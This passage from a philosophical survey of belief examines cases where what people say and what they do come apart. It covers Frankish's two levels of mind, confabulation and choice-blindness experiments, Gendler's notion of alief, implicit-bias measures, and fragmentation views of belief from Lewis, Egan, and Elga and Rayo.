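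In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici raises the more general worry that we may find a belief whenever we look for one, even if there was none until we looked. Similarly, a refrigerator light is on whenever we open the door, and we can't tell by looking whether it was on before. Mendelovici doesn't think our beliefs are like this, but she argues that introspection alone can't rule it out. For the woman at the river, better evidence would come from something she did before her neighbour spoke, such as telling a friend to take the footbridge.

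### Opinions and commitments

A question can lead someone to form what Daniel Dennett called an opinion. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he distinguished opinions from beliefs, which he understood as the states we attribute to people and animals to predict what they will do. An opinion requires language, because to have one is to bet on the truth of a particular sentence. A dog can therefore believe that there is food in its bowl without having an opinion about it.

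Social pressure often leads us to form opinions. As The Splintered Mind's *If You Want My Opinion* (2007) explains, someone who has to give an opinion may need to stop deliberating, find words for a vague thought and commit to them. A man leaves a cinema with mixed feelings, and a friend asks what he thought of the film. He says it was overrated. He had not put this into words before, but he may now defend it for the rest of the evening. His answer is sincere, though it does not report an opinion he held when the film ended.

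Keith Frankish developed Dennett's distinction into a theory of two levels of mind. In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), he rejects what he calls the "unity of belief" assumption, that everything we call belief is a state of one basic kind. His *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011) describes the lower level as a set of dispositions to act, much like those in Stalnaker's definition of belief. These dispositions are unconscious and come in degrees, and we acquire them without deciding to. An upper-level belief is a commitment to a policy of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. We make this commitment when we make up our minds, and it is all-or-nothing. The Brains Blog's *Belief and Knowledge* gives the example of a juror who weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty. According to the post, philosophers generally have this kind of state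 in mind when they discuss belief.

On Frankish's theory, an upper-level belief affects what people do only through the lower level, where they have a strong, usually unconscious desire to carry out their commitments. Suppose the woman has made up her mind that the footbridge is safe. She uses that premise when she works out what time her friend will arrive. On the way to work, she may be thinking about something else and so do no conscious reasoning in which she could use it. Or she may remember the premise, but a strong desire to stay off the planks overrides her desire to act on it. If she keeps acting on the premise for long enough, she may gradually acquire the lower-level belief too.

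On this theory, someone who sincerely says that a bridge is safe, and understands what she is saying, normally has the upper-level belief. Her words are much weaker evidence of her lower-level belief, which depends on her dispositions. So the woman's answer and her route could both be good evidence, but of different states. Frankish also allows conduct to count against an upper-level belief. If she repeatedly ignored the premise even in conscious reasoning, we would doubt that she had ever committed to it.

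Lisa Bortolotti has asked why being conscious, being under our control and being all-or-nothing should go together in beliefs. A person can be fairly sure of something and know that she is. Frankish replies that these features need not go together, but that two kinds of state, each with its own set of features, would best explain how people use the word "belief". On his view, "fairly sure" describes how firmly someone holds a commitment, which depends on her confidence at the lower level. A reviewer of Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees little reason to think that the book's many distinctions fall into two neat kinds. Perhaps our everyday concept of belief is not well defined.

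Peter Carruthers goes further and denies that the upper level has any attitudes of its own. Frankish replies that it has virtual attitudes, which are partly made up of lower-level ones. This concedes a good deal to Carruthers, since a conscious belief then depends on what the person unconsciously wants and believes about her own policies. But it also explains why making up one's mind sometimes has so little effect.

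Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that several explanations of why people's words and conduct differ assume that our unconscious states have more or less the same structure as a conscious judgement or assertion. If they don't, there may be no sentence that exactly expresses the woman's habit of taking the road bridge, and "The footbridge is dangerous" would be only our rough translation of it.

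### Putting a practice into words

People reason according to many principles they have never stated. In *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, Pettit (1998) calls these practical beliefs. He distinguishes them from behavioural beliefs, which require only acting as if a claim were true, and from judgmental beliefs, which also require a readiness to assent to it. Someone with a practical belief treats certain considerations as reasons, as the claim would entitle her to do, but may be unable to put the claim into words.

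His first example is modus ponens, the rule of logic that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". A woman knows that the library is closed if it is Sunday, and she knows it is Sunday. She concludes the library is closed, and she objects if a friend grants both points but still wants to go. She may never have heard of a conditional or an entailment, but if a logician states the rule for her, she will recognise it as something she accepted all along.

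Stating such a principle can be harder than it looks. Pettit describes how people reason about whether something is red. They first say that an object can't be red because it doesn't look red, but withdraw the objection when they notice that even ripe tomatoes don't look red in this light. They change the light, the object looks red, and they conclude that it is red. They also discount the opinion of anyone colour-blind. Pettit sums up their principle as the rule that red things are exactly those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions. One of these people, asked without warning what makes a thing red, might sincerely say just that it looks red, but her reasoning about the tomatoes shows that she follows a more complicated rule.

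Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, makes a similar point about our skill at predicting other people, which he calls a craft. Much of what we learn in acquiring this skill never takes the form of propositions, and our theory of it may be false. Pettit's remedy is to consider what we would say about many particular cases, real and imagined, and to work out the principle from those answers. A person who does this finds out which principle would justify the inferences she already makes, whereas Evans's method has her ask whether the principle is true.

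Nobody could put all of their practical beliefs into words and then reason only from those words. Pettit takes this lesson from Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, that together imply Z, but refuses to accept Z until Achilles adds a third premise, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds it, and the Tortoise demands a fourth premise, which links the first three to Z. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise can reach Z only by drawing the conclusion without asking for another premise. Even a complete record of someone's answers would therefore leave out some of what guides her.

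### Mistaken explanations

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they do what they do. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied it had any effect.

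In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to make particular answers to later questions more likely. For example, the pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, these cues raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Students who named Tide tended to explain their answer by saying that it was well known or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what makes people act. Outside observers who share those ideas tend to guess the same causes.

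Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this set an unfair standard. The effect of the word pairs shows up only when we compare groups, which no student could do. If the word pairs doubled the number of students who gave a target answer, about half of those who gave it might have done so anyway, and those students would have been right to say that the words made no difference to them.

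Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, also questioned the stockings study. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and may have preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far. They would then have favoured the last pair without caring where it lay. That would make it reasonable for them to deny that position mattered, but not to claim that one pair had a finer knit. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the timing and wording of the questions also matter. People describe their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when asked afterwards why they did it.

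Asking people for their reasons can also change what they think. Gertler describes research by Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993) on people reflecting on why they feel as they do about a romantic partner. They tend to give reasons that are plausible, easy to recall and easy to put into words, but that may not be the real causes of their feelings. Their attitudes often then move towards those reasons. Gertler applies this to beliefs with an invented example. Lucy has long believed that she will marry Schroeder, a pianist with poor prospects. Someone asks about their future on a day when she is worried about money. She says she doubts they will marry, and she may then stop believing that they will.

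Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individual mistaken explanations, which meets part of Smith and Miller's objection. In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at once on only 13% of the switched trials, or about 26% when the researchers included people who said later that they had suspected something. Many of the rest explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

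The researchers called this choice blindness. The participants may still have had access to their reasons when they chose. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar faces they had pointed to, or kept quiet about the switch out of politeness. A man who says he likes the earrings may also be telling the truth about the photograph in front of him. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants detected the switch 80% of the time. People can evidently remember more about a choice than they report when simply asked why they made it.

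Choosing a face reveals a preference rather than a belief about how things are. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested something closer to belief. They gave 160 people a survey of moral statements and used a trick sheet of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements after the participants had rated them. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. In a later study of political opinions, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that participants' views were still closer to the altered answers a week later, and that the shift was larger among those who had argued for the altered answers.

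These participants may have had no settled view before the survey, or they may have had one but trusted the sheet, which seemed to show their own answers, and formed a new judgement while defending those answers. The researchers measured the change by asking more questions, so we don't know whether it affected what anyone did.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that we know our current evaluations and plans better than an observer does, even when we are wrong about what caused them. The shoppers, for example, presumably knew which stockings they judged best. Our memory of past opinions is less reliable. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) used group discussion to change high-school students' views on busing pupils to integrate schools. The students then recalled their original views as closer to their new ones than they had actually been.

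If the neighbour then asked the woman why she takes the road bridge, she might say she has always gone that way. The experiments give him reason to doubt that explanation, but much less reason to doubt that she judged the footbridge safe when she told him it was.

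## When considered judgement and everyday conduct disagree

The woman at the river is hard to classify because she has a settled judgement but acts against it every working day. Philosophers have described two other people in a similar position whose conduct has wider consequences than hers.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing, and argues for it sincerely. Yet when she looks round a new class, the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white or Asian student, though her black students do just as well as the rest. These impressions affect her grading. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant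 is clever. She may know this and try to correct it, but she can't monitor herself all the time.

Christopher Peacocke described the other case in *Being Known* (1999). An examiner judges that degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, and has excellent reasons for thinking so. But when she hires people or writes recommendations, she doesn't treat the degrees as equal. Peacocke concluded that she makes the judgement but doesn't really have the belief.

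### Belief follows the conduct

Peacocke's verdict is attractive if we want to predict how the examiner will treat the next pile of applications. David Hunter, whose definition of belief is close to Stalnaker's, reached a similar verdict about some such cases. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, but she is alienated from that belief, as a smoker may be alienated from his desire for a cigarette. If he had to choose, Schwitzgebel would also attribute the racist belief to her, because her students and colleagues have to deal with her daily behaviour, and her reflective moments are rare.

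*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* groups conscious judgement with speech, as something a person can do silently when she is unwilling or unable to assert a claim aloud. If that is right, Juliet's private judgements are the same kind of evidence that she believes in equality as her spoken claims, rather than a second, independent kind.

But her judgement does affect her conduct. She reacts with shock to openly racist remarks, and she sometimes tries to interpret a black student's comments generously. Schwitzgebel also uses Hunter's own definition to argue against him. Someone who wants to hold true views and rejects a claim as false is, in at least that respect, not treating the world as if the claim were true. So an alienated belief is always incomplete to some extent.

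### Belief follows the judgement

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler take the opposite view, that belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet formed her opinion by looking at the evidence and would presumably change it if the evidence changed, while her surprise at a clever black student persists whatever she reads. Zimmerman adds that if a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or to argue with him about where the bin is. Both would make sense if he believed it was still there.

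So something else must explain his walk across the room, and Gendler calls it alief. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, some 4,000 feet above the floor. A reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. People who walk out to the middle believe that the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it. But they also alieve something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

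A typical alief has three parts, which tend to become active together because past experience, or evolution, has associated them:

- a representation, such as the look of a cliff edge;
- a feeling, such as fear;
- the readying of a movement, such as stepping back.

The movement becomes more likely but may not follow. The surroundings or a passing thought can set off the whole cluster, and the person may not notice. Most aliefs agree with our beliefs, so we don't notice them. A wooden porch looks solid, and the sight of it readies the same steps we intend to take. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop readies a retreat while the visitor intends to go forward, so the retreat competes with the intention.

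Gendler rules out more familiar explanations. The visitor is not deceiving herself, since she readily says that the walkway is safe. She hasn't forgotten that it is solid, or she would do something more drastic than hesitate. She also doesn't seem to be worrying about a small risk. Gendler says that if she had to cross a glass bridge to rescue her own child, she would be certain of reaching the other side and would still shudder.

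Alief differs from what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief, which people drop when it becomes inconvenient. Price's example was a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks straight under it without qualms if he is about to miss his train. The visitor to the Skywalk can't put her fear aside in this way. All she can do is shut her eyes to block the sight that causes it.

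### Why alief might not be belief

Gendler argues that alief, unlike belief, doesn't involve regarding anything as true. Her evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In a 1986 study, people watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". Although they had chosen which label went where, they were reluctant to consume sugar from the second bottle. In a follow-up, the second bottle's label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant, though less so. The word "cyanide" apparently put them off, even though they didn't believe the bottle contained any and the label prompted them to imagine that it didn't.

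Gendler also points out that we revise a belief when we learn that it is false, whereas an alief may persist until we acquire new associations. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, distinguishes the claim that a state must respond to evidence in some way to be a belief at all from the claim that beliefs ought to respond to evidence. Gendler needs the first claim, because someone who accepted only the second could say that the frightened visitor has an irrational belief that she should have given up.

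If the woman at the river sets out to cross the footbridge and turns back at the sight of the water, we could say that she believes the bridge is safe but alieves that it is dangerous. This description fits less well if she calmly plans her route the night before and never considers the footbridge. A thought can also trigger an alief, but we would then expect some sign of fear while she is planning.

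Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold him. The man's reactions conflict with that belief in only a few ways, and he doesn't draw further conclusions from the supposed danger. Juliet's reactions are much more varied and include conscious judgements, for example that a particular essay is weak or that another applicant is cleverer. Schwitzgebel therefore doubts that we can dismiss her reactions as mere habit or association.

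He also thinks that Gendler and Zimmerman exaggerate how differently the two sides of the mind respond to evidence. Habits can adapt readily. When he starts using a new car park, he may set off towards it from his office without thinking. But considered judgements can be stubborn, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their belief in racial equality if there were good evidence against it. His moral worry is that if belief is whatever we sincerely endorse, Juliet may think she has no more work to do once her opinions are right. He calls this a "noxiously comfortable" view of ourselves.

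### Whether these states respond to reasons

In *Against Alief*, Eric Mandelbaum (2013) doubts that we need a new kind of mental state. He asks whether the representation in an alief has propositional structure, as the thought *that bottle contains cyanide* does. If it does, it can be true or false and can serve as a premise, and it looks like an ordinary belief that happens to be unconscious. Fear and readiness to move don't distinguish an alief from a belief, because beliefs can cause these too. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be afraid and ready to run.

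If the alief is instead only a string of associated ideas (cyanide, danger, avoid), Mandelbaum argues, it wouldn't explain why Rozin's participants avoided one bottle and not the window or the experimenter. He contrasts them with people in an experiment by Lawrence Williams and John Bargh (2008) who, after holding a warm cup of coffee, reportedly became friendlier in general rather than friendlier towards the cup. Christopher Chabris and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in 2019, so it is a poor example of how associations work, but an associative account still has to explain why Rozin's participants avoided that bottle in particular.

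His other argument concerns inference. People will pay more for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but George Newman and colleagues (2011) found that this premium is much smaller if the clothing has been washed. Suppose a fan of George Clooney unconsciously thinks his bandana contains something of his essence. She knows that washing removes things from cloth, and concludes that it has removed the essence. Mandelbaum thinks associations alone can't explain the smaller premium, since people don't dislike clean clothes. But some fans may just want a trace of Clooney's sweat or scent. They would then be reasoning from an ordinary belief about laundry, and the example would not be evidence about alief.

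Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, applies the same idea to implicit bias, meaning reactions like Juliet's. If these biases are associations, repeatedly seeing black faces alongside pleasant words should change them, but hearing arguments should not. An experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2005) counts against the view that they are associations. Participants learned to like or dislike certain people, and then learned whom those people liked and disliked. On an implicit measure, participants tended to favour anyone whom a disliked person disliked. If they had only been forming associations, the two unpleasant ones should have made them like the new person less. They seem to have reasoned, perhaps unconsciously, that their enemy's enemy was their friend.

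This doesn't show that implicit biases are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias* mention Alex Madva's argument that associations can also form and change rapidly, so a sudden change is not in itself a sign of reasoning. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if methods that don't work by association change some biases, both the purely associative view and Mandelbaum's alternative are false. Associative and non-associative processes might then both contribute.

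Neil Levy (2015) proposes a category between association and belief called "patchy endorsements". According to Lee's *A Dispositional Account of Aversive Racism*, Levy agrees with Mandelbaum that implicit attitudes have propositional structure, but thinks they are too insensitive to the rest of what a person thinks to count as beliefs. The experiments on bottles and clothing illustrate this if we accept Mandelbaum's reading of them. The state behind the price of the bandana is sensitive to washing, but the state behind the reluctance to drink is largely insensitive to the word "not". *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* adds that beliefs affect behaviour in ways that ordinary observers can predict, and that implicit attitudes don't. Albahari (2014) keeps alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims.

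 Levy's proposal leaves open how many inferences a state has to support before it counts as a belief.

### Two beliefs at once, or one at a time

If Mandelbaum is right, Juliet may believe that the races are intellectually equal and also believe that they are not. The best argument for this view is that the first belief would explain what she says in debates, and the second would explain what she concludes about students and applicants. She might not notice the contradiction if her mind stores the two beliefs separately.

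Mandelbaum thinks that contradictory beliefs are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that people can believe both that dogs are made out of paper and that they aren't. He holds that we automatically believe whatever we consider, and reject it only afterwards. But if considering a claim is enough to make us believe it, the racist belief would hardly distinguish Juliet from anyone else who has thought about the question.

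Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say that she believes both things. We would have to add that she is egalitarian in some respects and not in others, and he thinks that talk of two beliefs adds nothing to that description. He also argues that nobody can have most of the dispositions that go with a belief and most of those that go with its opposite. He admits that this argument comes close to assuming his own theory. Someone who identifies beliefs with stored representations has no reason to accept it, unless a representation must be well integrated with the rest of the mind to count as a belief.

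Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases a person's credence changes with the situation. Juliet would be confident of equality during a debate and much less confident in front of a new class. Her belief and conduct would then match at each moment, as they would on Weatherson's view. The idea also fits Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings, and we would naturally say that he keeps forgetting.

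The shifting view has more trouble with Juliet. When she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else, we can still ask what she believes about race. She can also react in both ways at once. Schwitzgebel imagines her marking a black student's essay on intellectual equality, agreeing with its conclusion but giving it a lower mark than it deserves. Her credence in equality can't be both high and low at that moment.

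### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet neither fully believes in equality nor simply fails to believe in it. If we excused every gap in a person's dispositions, we could say anyone believed anything. So there must be a range of cases between having all the dispositions that go with a belief and having none of them, with no sharp line between believing and not believing. He thinks functionalists and representationalists should agree, because a state can play only part of the role they require of a belief.

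He compares Juliet to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He would call it stable if his son wanted to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. In the same way, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate. A black student advising another about Juliet's course can fairly say that Juliet doesn't believe in it. For a full answer, we have to describe how she reacts in different situations.

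She may have no doubt at all when she considers the question, so this is different from saying that she is 60% confident. A single number can't show that she argues for equality but is biased when she marks.

Ben's wife might well say, "You know the bridge is closed", and most philosophers would infer that he believes it, because they hold that we believe whatever we know. Schwitzgebel disagrees. He thinks that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, so Ben can know that the bridge is closed while only partly believing it.

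Lee wants to say something more definite about people like Juliet. She compares two people with the same average mood, one who nearly always feels neutral and one who swings between great happiness and great sadness. The average hides this difference, but a record of how their moods varied would show it. Lee proposes to describe attitudes by how they vary too, so that Juliet could have a stable but ambivalent attitude. This seems a useful addition to Schwitzgebel's view, since he also asks for a more detailed description.

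### Whether dispositionalism explains anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositionalism explains very little. Saying that Juliet's dispositions are mixed doesn't explain why she reacts as she does. Psychologists also want to know why people avoid evidence against their beliefs, and a theory of stored representations at least gives them possible mechanisms to look for.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, calls his account "superficial", meaning that it describes the pattern of dispositions and leaves aside whatever produces it. He defends this with the example of Andi. A future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in her belief box, yet she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. It would be strange to insist that she believes the sentence.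 Representationalists can reply that a sentence with so little influence isn't in the belief box, because being in the box depends on the role a sentence plays. But then they too rely on the sentence's effects to decide whether it is a belief.

More recently, dispositionalists have argued that their view can explain things that representationalism leaves out. When the examiner says that foreign degrees are equal, her colleagues expect her to act accordingly. If she doesn't, they can ask why she keeps turning down applicants from abroad. On this version of dispositionalism, these expectations partly determine what it is to have the belief. That would explain why people who discover a bias in themselves are usually troubled by it, and why they try to change their conduct rather than their stated view. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that inconsistency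 causes. But people are thought to relieve dissonance in the easiest way, and it might be easier for the examiner to stop saying that the degrees are equal.

The same account explains how saying we believe something can help us come to believe it. Once the examiner has declared her view, other people can hold her to it, and she may watch her own decisions more carefully.

Representationalists can accept all this and attribute it to social pressure, which changes people's mental states without being part of what belief is. The dispositionalist reply answers the charge that dispositionalism explains nothing, but it doesn't explain why Juliet was still surprised after all her reading. We need psychology to find out what produces her reactions.

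### How well implicit measures predict behaviour

Juliet and the examiner are invented. To study real people, psychologists use implicit measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes these as limiting how far people can rely on introspection or choose their answers strategically. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In one version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. Black faces share a key with unpleasant words in one round and with pleasant words in another. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score that indicates a preference for white people.

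In *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, Dai and Albarracin report that four meta-analyses found average correlations of 0.10 to 0.28 between implicit measures and behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) found an average of 0.27 for the Implicit Association Test (IAT) across many topics. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) looked only at racial and ethnic bias, and found about 0.15 for tests that compared black and white people. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues (2019) found 0.10 for behaviour towards social groups. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%.

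Even these figures may be too high. Dai and Albarracin point out that Greenwald's analysis counted intentions and judgements as behaviour. So did the fourth analysis, by Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2012), which covered a different kind of implicit measure. In one group of 11 reports from Cameron's analysis, only five measured what people did. The correlations in those five ranged from 0.17 to 0.71, and the highest was for attitudes to alcoholic drinks. Dai and Albarracin suggest that people may choose a beer largely by how much they like it, whereas deciding whom to hire is more complicated.

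Explicit attitudes predict behaviour better than implicit measures do, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.54. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because implicit measures usually test reactions to a whole group. A test about refusing to help a black homeless person might predict that refusal better than a test about black people in general. Reported beliefs also have weak correlations with behaviour, averaging 0.17.

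Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 492 studies to test whether changing people's scores on the measure also changes their conduct. They found that various procedures could shift the scores but had no overall effect on behaviour. If the scores reflected a major cause of discrimination, we would expect discrimination to fall when the scores did. However, most of the procedures were brief and had small effects, so any change in behaviour may have been too slight to detect.

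### What the weak correlations mean for each verdict

Those who think that belief follows conduct can't use an IAT score as a substitute for conduct, because a person who sorts faces and words in a biased way may still act fairly most of the time. This doesn't affect their verdict on Juliet, because Schwitzgebel stipulates that she is biased in many situations.

The results give some support to the view that belief follows judgement. If the state behind the score has little influence on what people do, we have less reason to call it a belief. But Gendler also claims that alief influences behaviour much more than philosophers have recognised, and these correlations don't support that claim. She would have to rely on other evidence, such as the hesitation of visitors on the Skywalk.

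A weak correlation shouldn't surprise someone who thinks Juliet has two contradictory beliefs, since a belief's effect depends on the person's desires and other beliefs. For the same reason, the correlation can't show that the second belief exists. Evidence that people draw inferences from that belief, like Gawronski's experiment, is more relevant.

The shifting view predicts that scores will vary from one occasion to another, and suggests that a score should predict behaviour better when both are measured on the same occasion. Most studies measure the two in a single session, but the correlations are still modest. Rowbottom could answer that taking a test and meeting a person are different situations, even when only minutes apart.

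If many people are in between believing and not believing, their reactions on a test should match their other behaviour only loosely. But a poor test would also produce a loose match. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to observe the same people in many situations and see whether each person's inconsistencies form the stable pattern that Lee's proposal implies.

The examiner's university could give her pairs of applications that differ only in the country where the applicant took a degree, and see whom she chooses. This is more direct than any test of reaction times.

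## Information that reaches one task and not another

Ben drives towards a bridge he has read is closed, though he has no fear of the other route or prejudice against it. He could tell anyone who asked that the bridge is closed, but he doesn't use that information at the wheel. Several philosophers think minds often work like this. On their view, which they call fragmentation, a person's information is divided into parts, and different tasks use different parts.

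### A street, a railway and an atlas

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis used an example from his own mistakes about Princeton, where he taught. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three claims could not all be true.

Lewis said that his beliefs had been split into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street and another the direction of the railway. Both contained the claim that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three claims, so he never believed the contradiction they formed together. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded instead that both ran northeast–southwest.

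This also explains how he could hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lewis held that we avoid this by not combining premises from different fragments.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the track. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and to get from one to the other he sets off at right angles to both.

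Ramsey's comparison of belief to a map suggests that a person has only one map. Many formal theories assume this too, representing everything someone believes by a single set of possible worlds, which are the complete ways things might be that the person has not ruled out. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* calls this the Unified Picture and notes its large role in epistemic logic and decision theory. But a map on which the street and the railway both run east–west wrongly predicts where Lewis will point on the train, and a map on which both run north–south wrongly predicts where he will point on the street. No set of worlds fits all three of his claims, because they are not all true in any possible world.

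Egan argues that letting the single map contain contradictions would not help. It is hard to say what would satisfy anyone's desires if a street both did and did not run east–west, so we can't use Stalnaker's definition to predict how such a believer would act. Lewis also behaves sensibly in each place, as if he had one consistent map for the street and another for the train. Egan therefore borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion that belief is less like a map than like an atlas, from which we choose different pages on different occasions.

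Stalnaker had his own reason to allow that a person's dispositions at one time may arise from several belief states. If possible worlds represent what someone believes, then a person who believes both "P" and "if P, then Q" in a single state must also believe "Q", and anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic in a single state must believe every theorem. Real people often miss such consequences. If a person can have several belief states, she can hold the two premises separately and never draw the conclusion.

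Egan tells a true story about a friend who did this. The friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed and the television went dark. He went upstairs to check his email instead and tried to turn on his computer. When nothing happened, he was embarrassed. He had obviously known that the computer needed electricity, and walking upstairs to use it was a deliberate action, not a reflex.

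Stalnaker also described a shrewd chess player who can't explain his strategy. In Egan's version, Ron plays expertly in a common room while giving sincere but terrible advice to classmates at the next board. Because he does both at once, we have to say which information guides his moves and which guides his advice, not just which information he uses at which time. The same division could explain how Juliet agrees with an essay while marking it too low, which a credence that shifts between situations could not explain.

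New evidence must sometimes reach only some of the separate sets of beliefs that guide a person's actions. Egan points out that if it always reached all of them, they would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to see how anyone's beliefs became fragmented in the first place. He also thinks that fragmentation can be useful. Someone who sometimes forms beliefs in an unreliable way is better off if a bad belief affects only part of what she does. People also don't need all their beliefs for every task. A driver in Baltimore, for example, doesn't need to have the streets of New Brunswick in mind.

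### What an access table records

Elga and Rayo (2019) make this idea more precise in *Fragmentation and information access*. They begin with the telephone directories of the early 1980s. Computer hackers prized the reverse directory, which listed the same names and numbers as the ordinary one but in order of number. A hacker who had only a number could find the name in seconds with the reverse directory, but might need days with the ordinary one. The two books contained the same information but made it available for different tasks.

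Human memory has the same feature. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. He can say at once where she lives if someone mentions her name, but he can't remember who lives in 23-H when someone asks.

Elga and Rayo's main example is a word puzzle. Many people can't think of an answer when asked whether any English word ends in "mt". Yet when they see "dreamt", they immediately know that it is an English word ending in those letters. They learned to spell it years ago, so they already had the answer.

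An access table has a row for each kind of choice a person might face, and each row gives the information that is immediately available to her for that choice. The credences in this table are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Relevant information available | Credence that some English word ends in "mt" |
|---|---|---|
| She hears the question without an example | None | 0.2 |
| She sees the word "dreamt" | "Dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" | 0.99 |

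To predict what she will do, we find the row for her situation and apply the usual expected-utility formula to the credences in that row:

EU(a, c) = Σ P<sub>c</sub>(s) × U(a, s)

Here c is the situation, and P<sub>c</sub>(s) is her credence in s in that situation. The other symbols have the same meaning as before.

Suppose someone offers her a bet in which she gains 50 cents if any English word ends in "mt" and loses 50 cents if none does. If she has to decide before she can search her memory, her expected loss is 30 cents, since (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 50) = −30, and she should refuse. If she has just seen "dreamt", her expected gain is 49 cents, since (0.99 × 50) − (0.01 × 50) = 49, and she should accept.

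No single credence gives both results. If we give her an intermediate credence of about 0.6, her expected gain is 10 cents in either situation, and we wrongly predict that she will take the bet both times. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) build a full decision theory that represents one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different choice. In their theory, further obvious logical truths become available to a person as her attention shifts.

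One could instead say that she acquires the belief that there is such a word only when she sees "dreamt". But something about her earlier state of mind must explain why she recognises the word at once, and the natural explanation is that she remembered how to spell it. We would then have to say which memories she can recall in answer to which questions, which is the information an access table records.

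The tables also describe some conflicts more precisely than we could by saying that a person holds two contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men from police line-ups, but who confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Another witness does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, yet on either task they would send the police after different men. A table captures this difference because it lists which description each witness uses for which task. Neither witness is simply unsure, since an unsure witness would hesitate.

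A table does not by itself settle what someone believes. Lewis counted a claim among his own beliefs if any fragment contained it. Elga and Rayo think this is too simple. They side with Schwitzgebel and use the table to work out how many of a belief's associated dispositions the person has.

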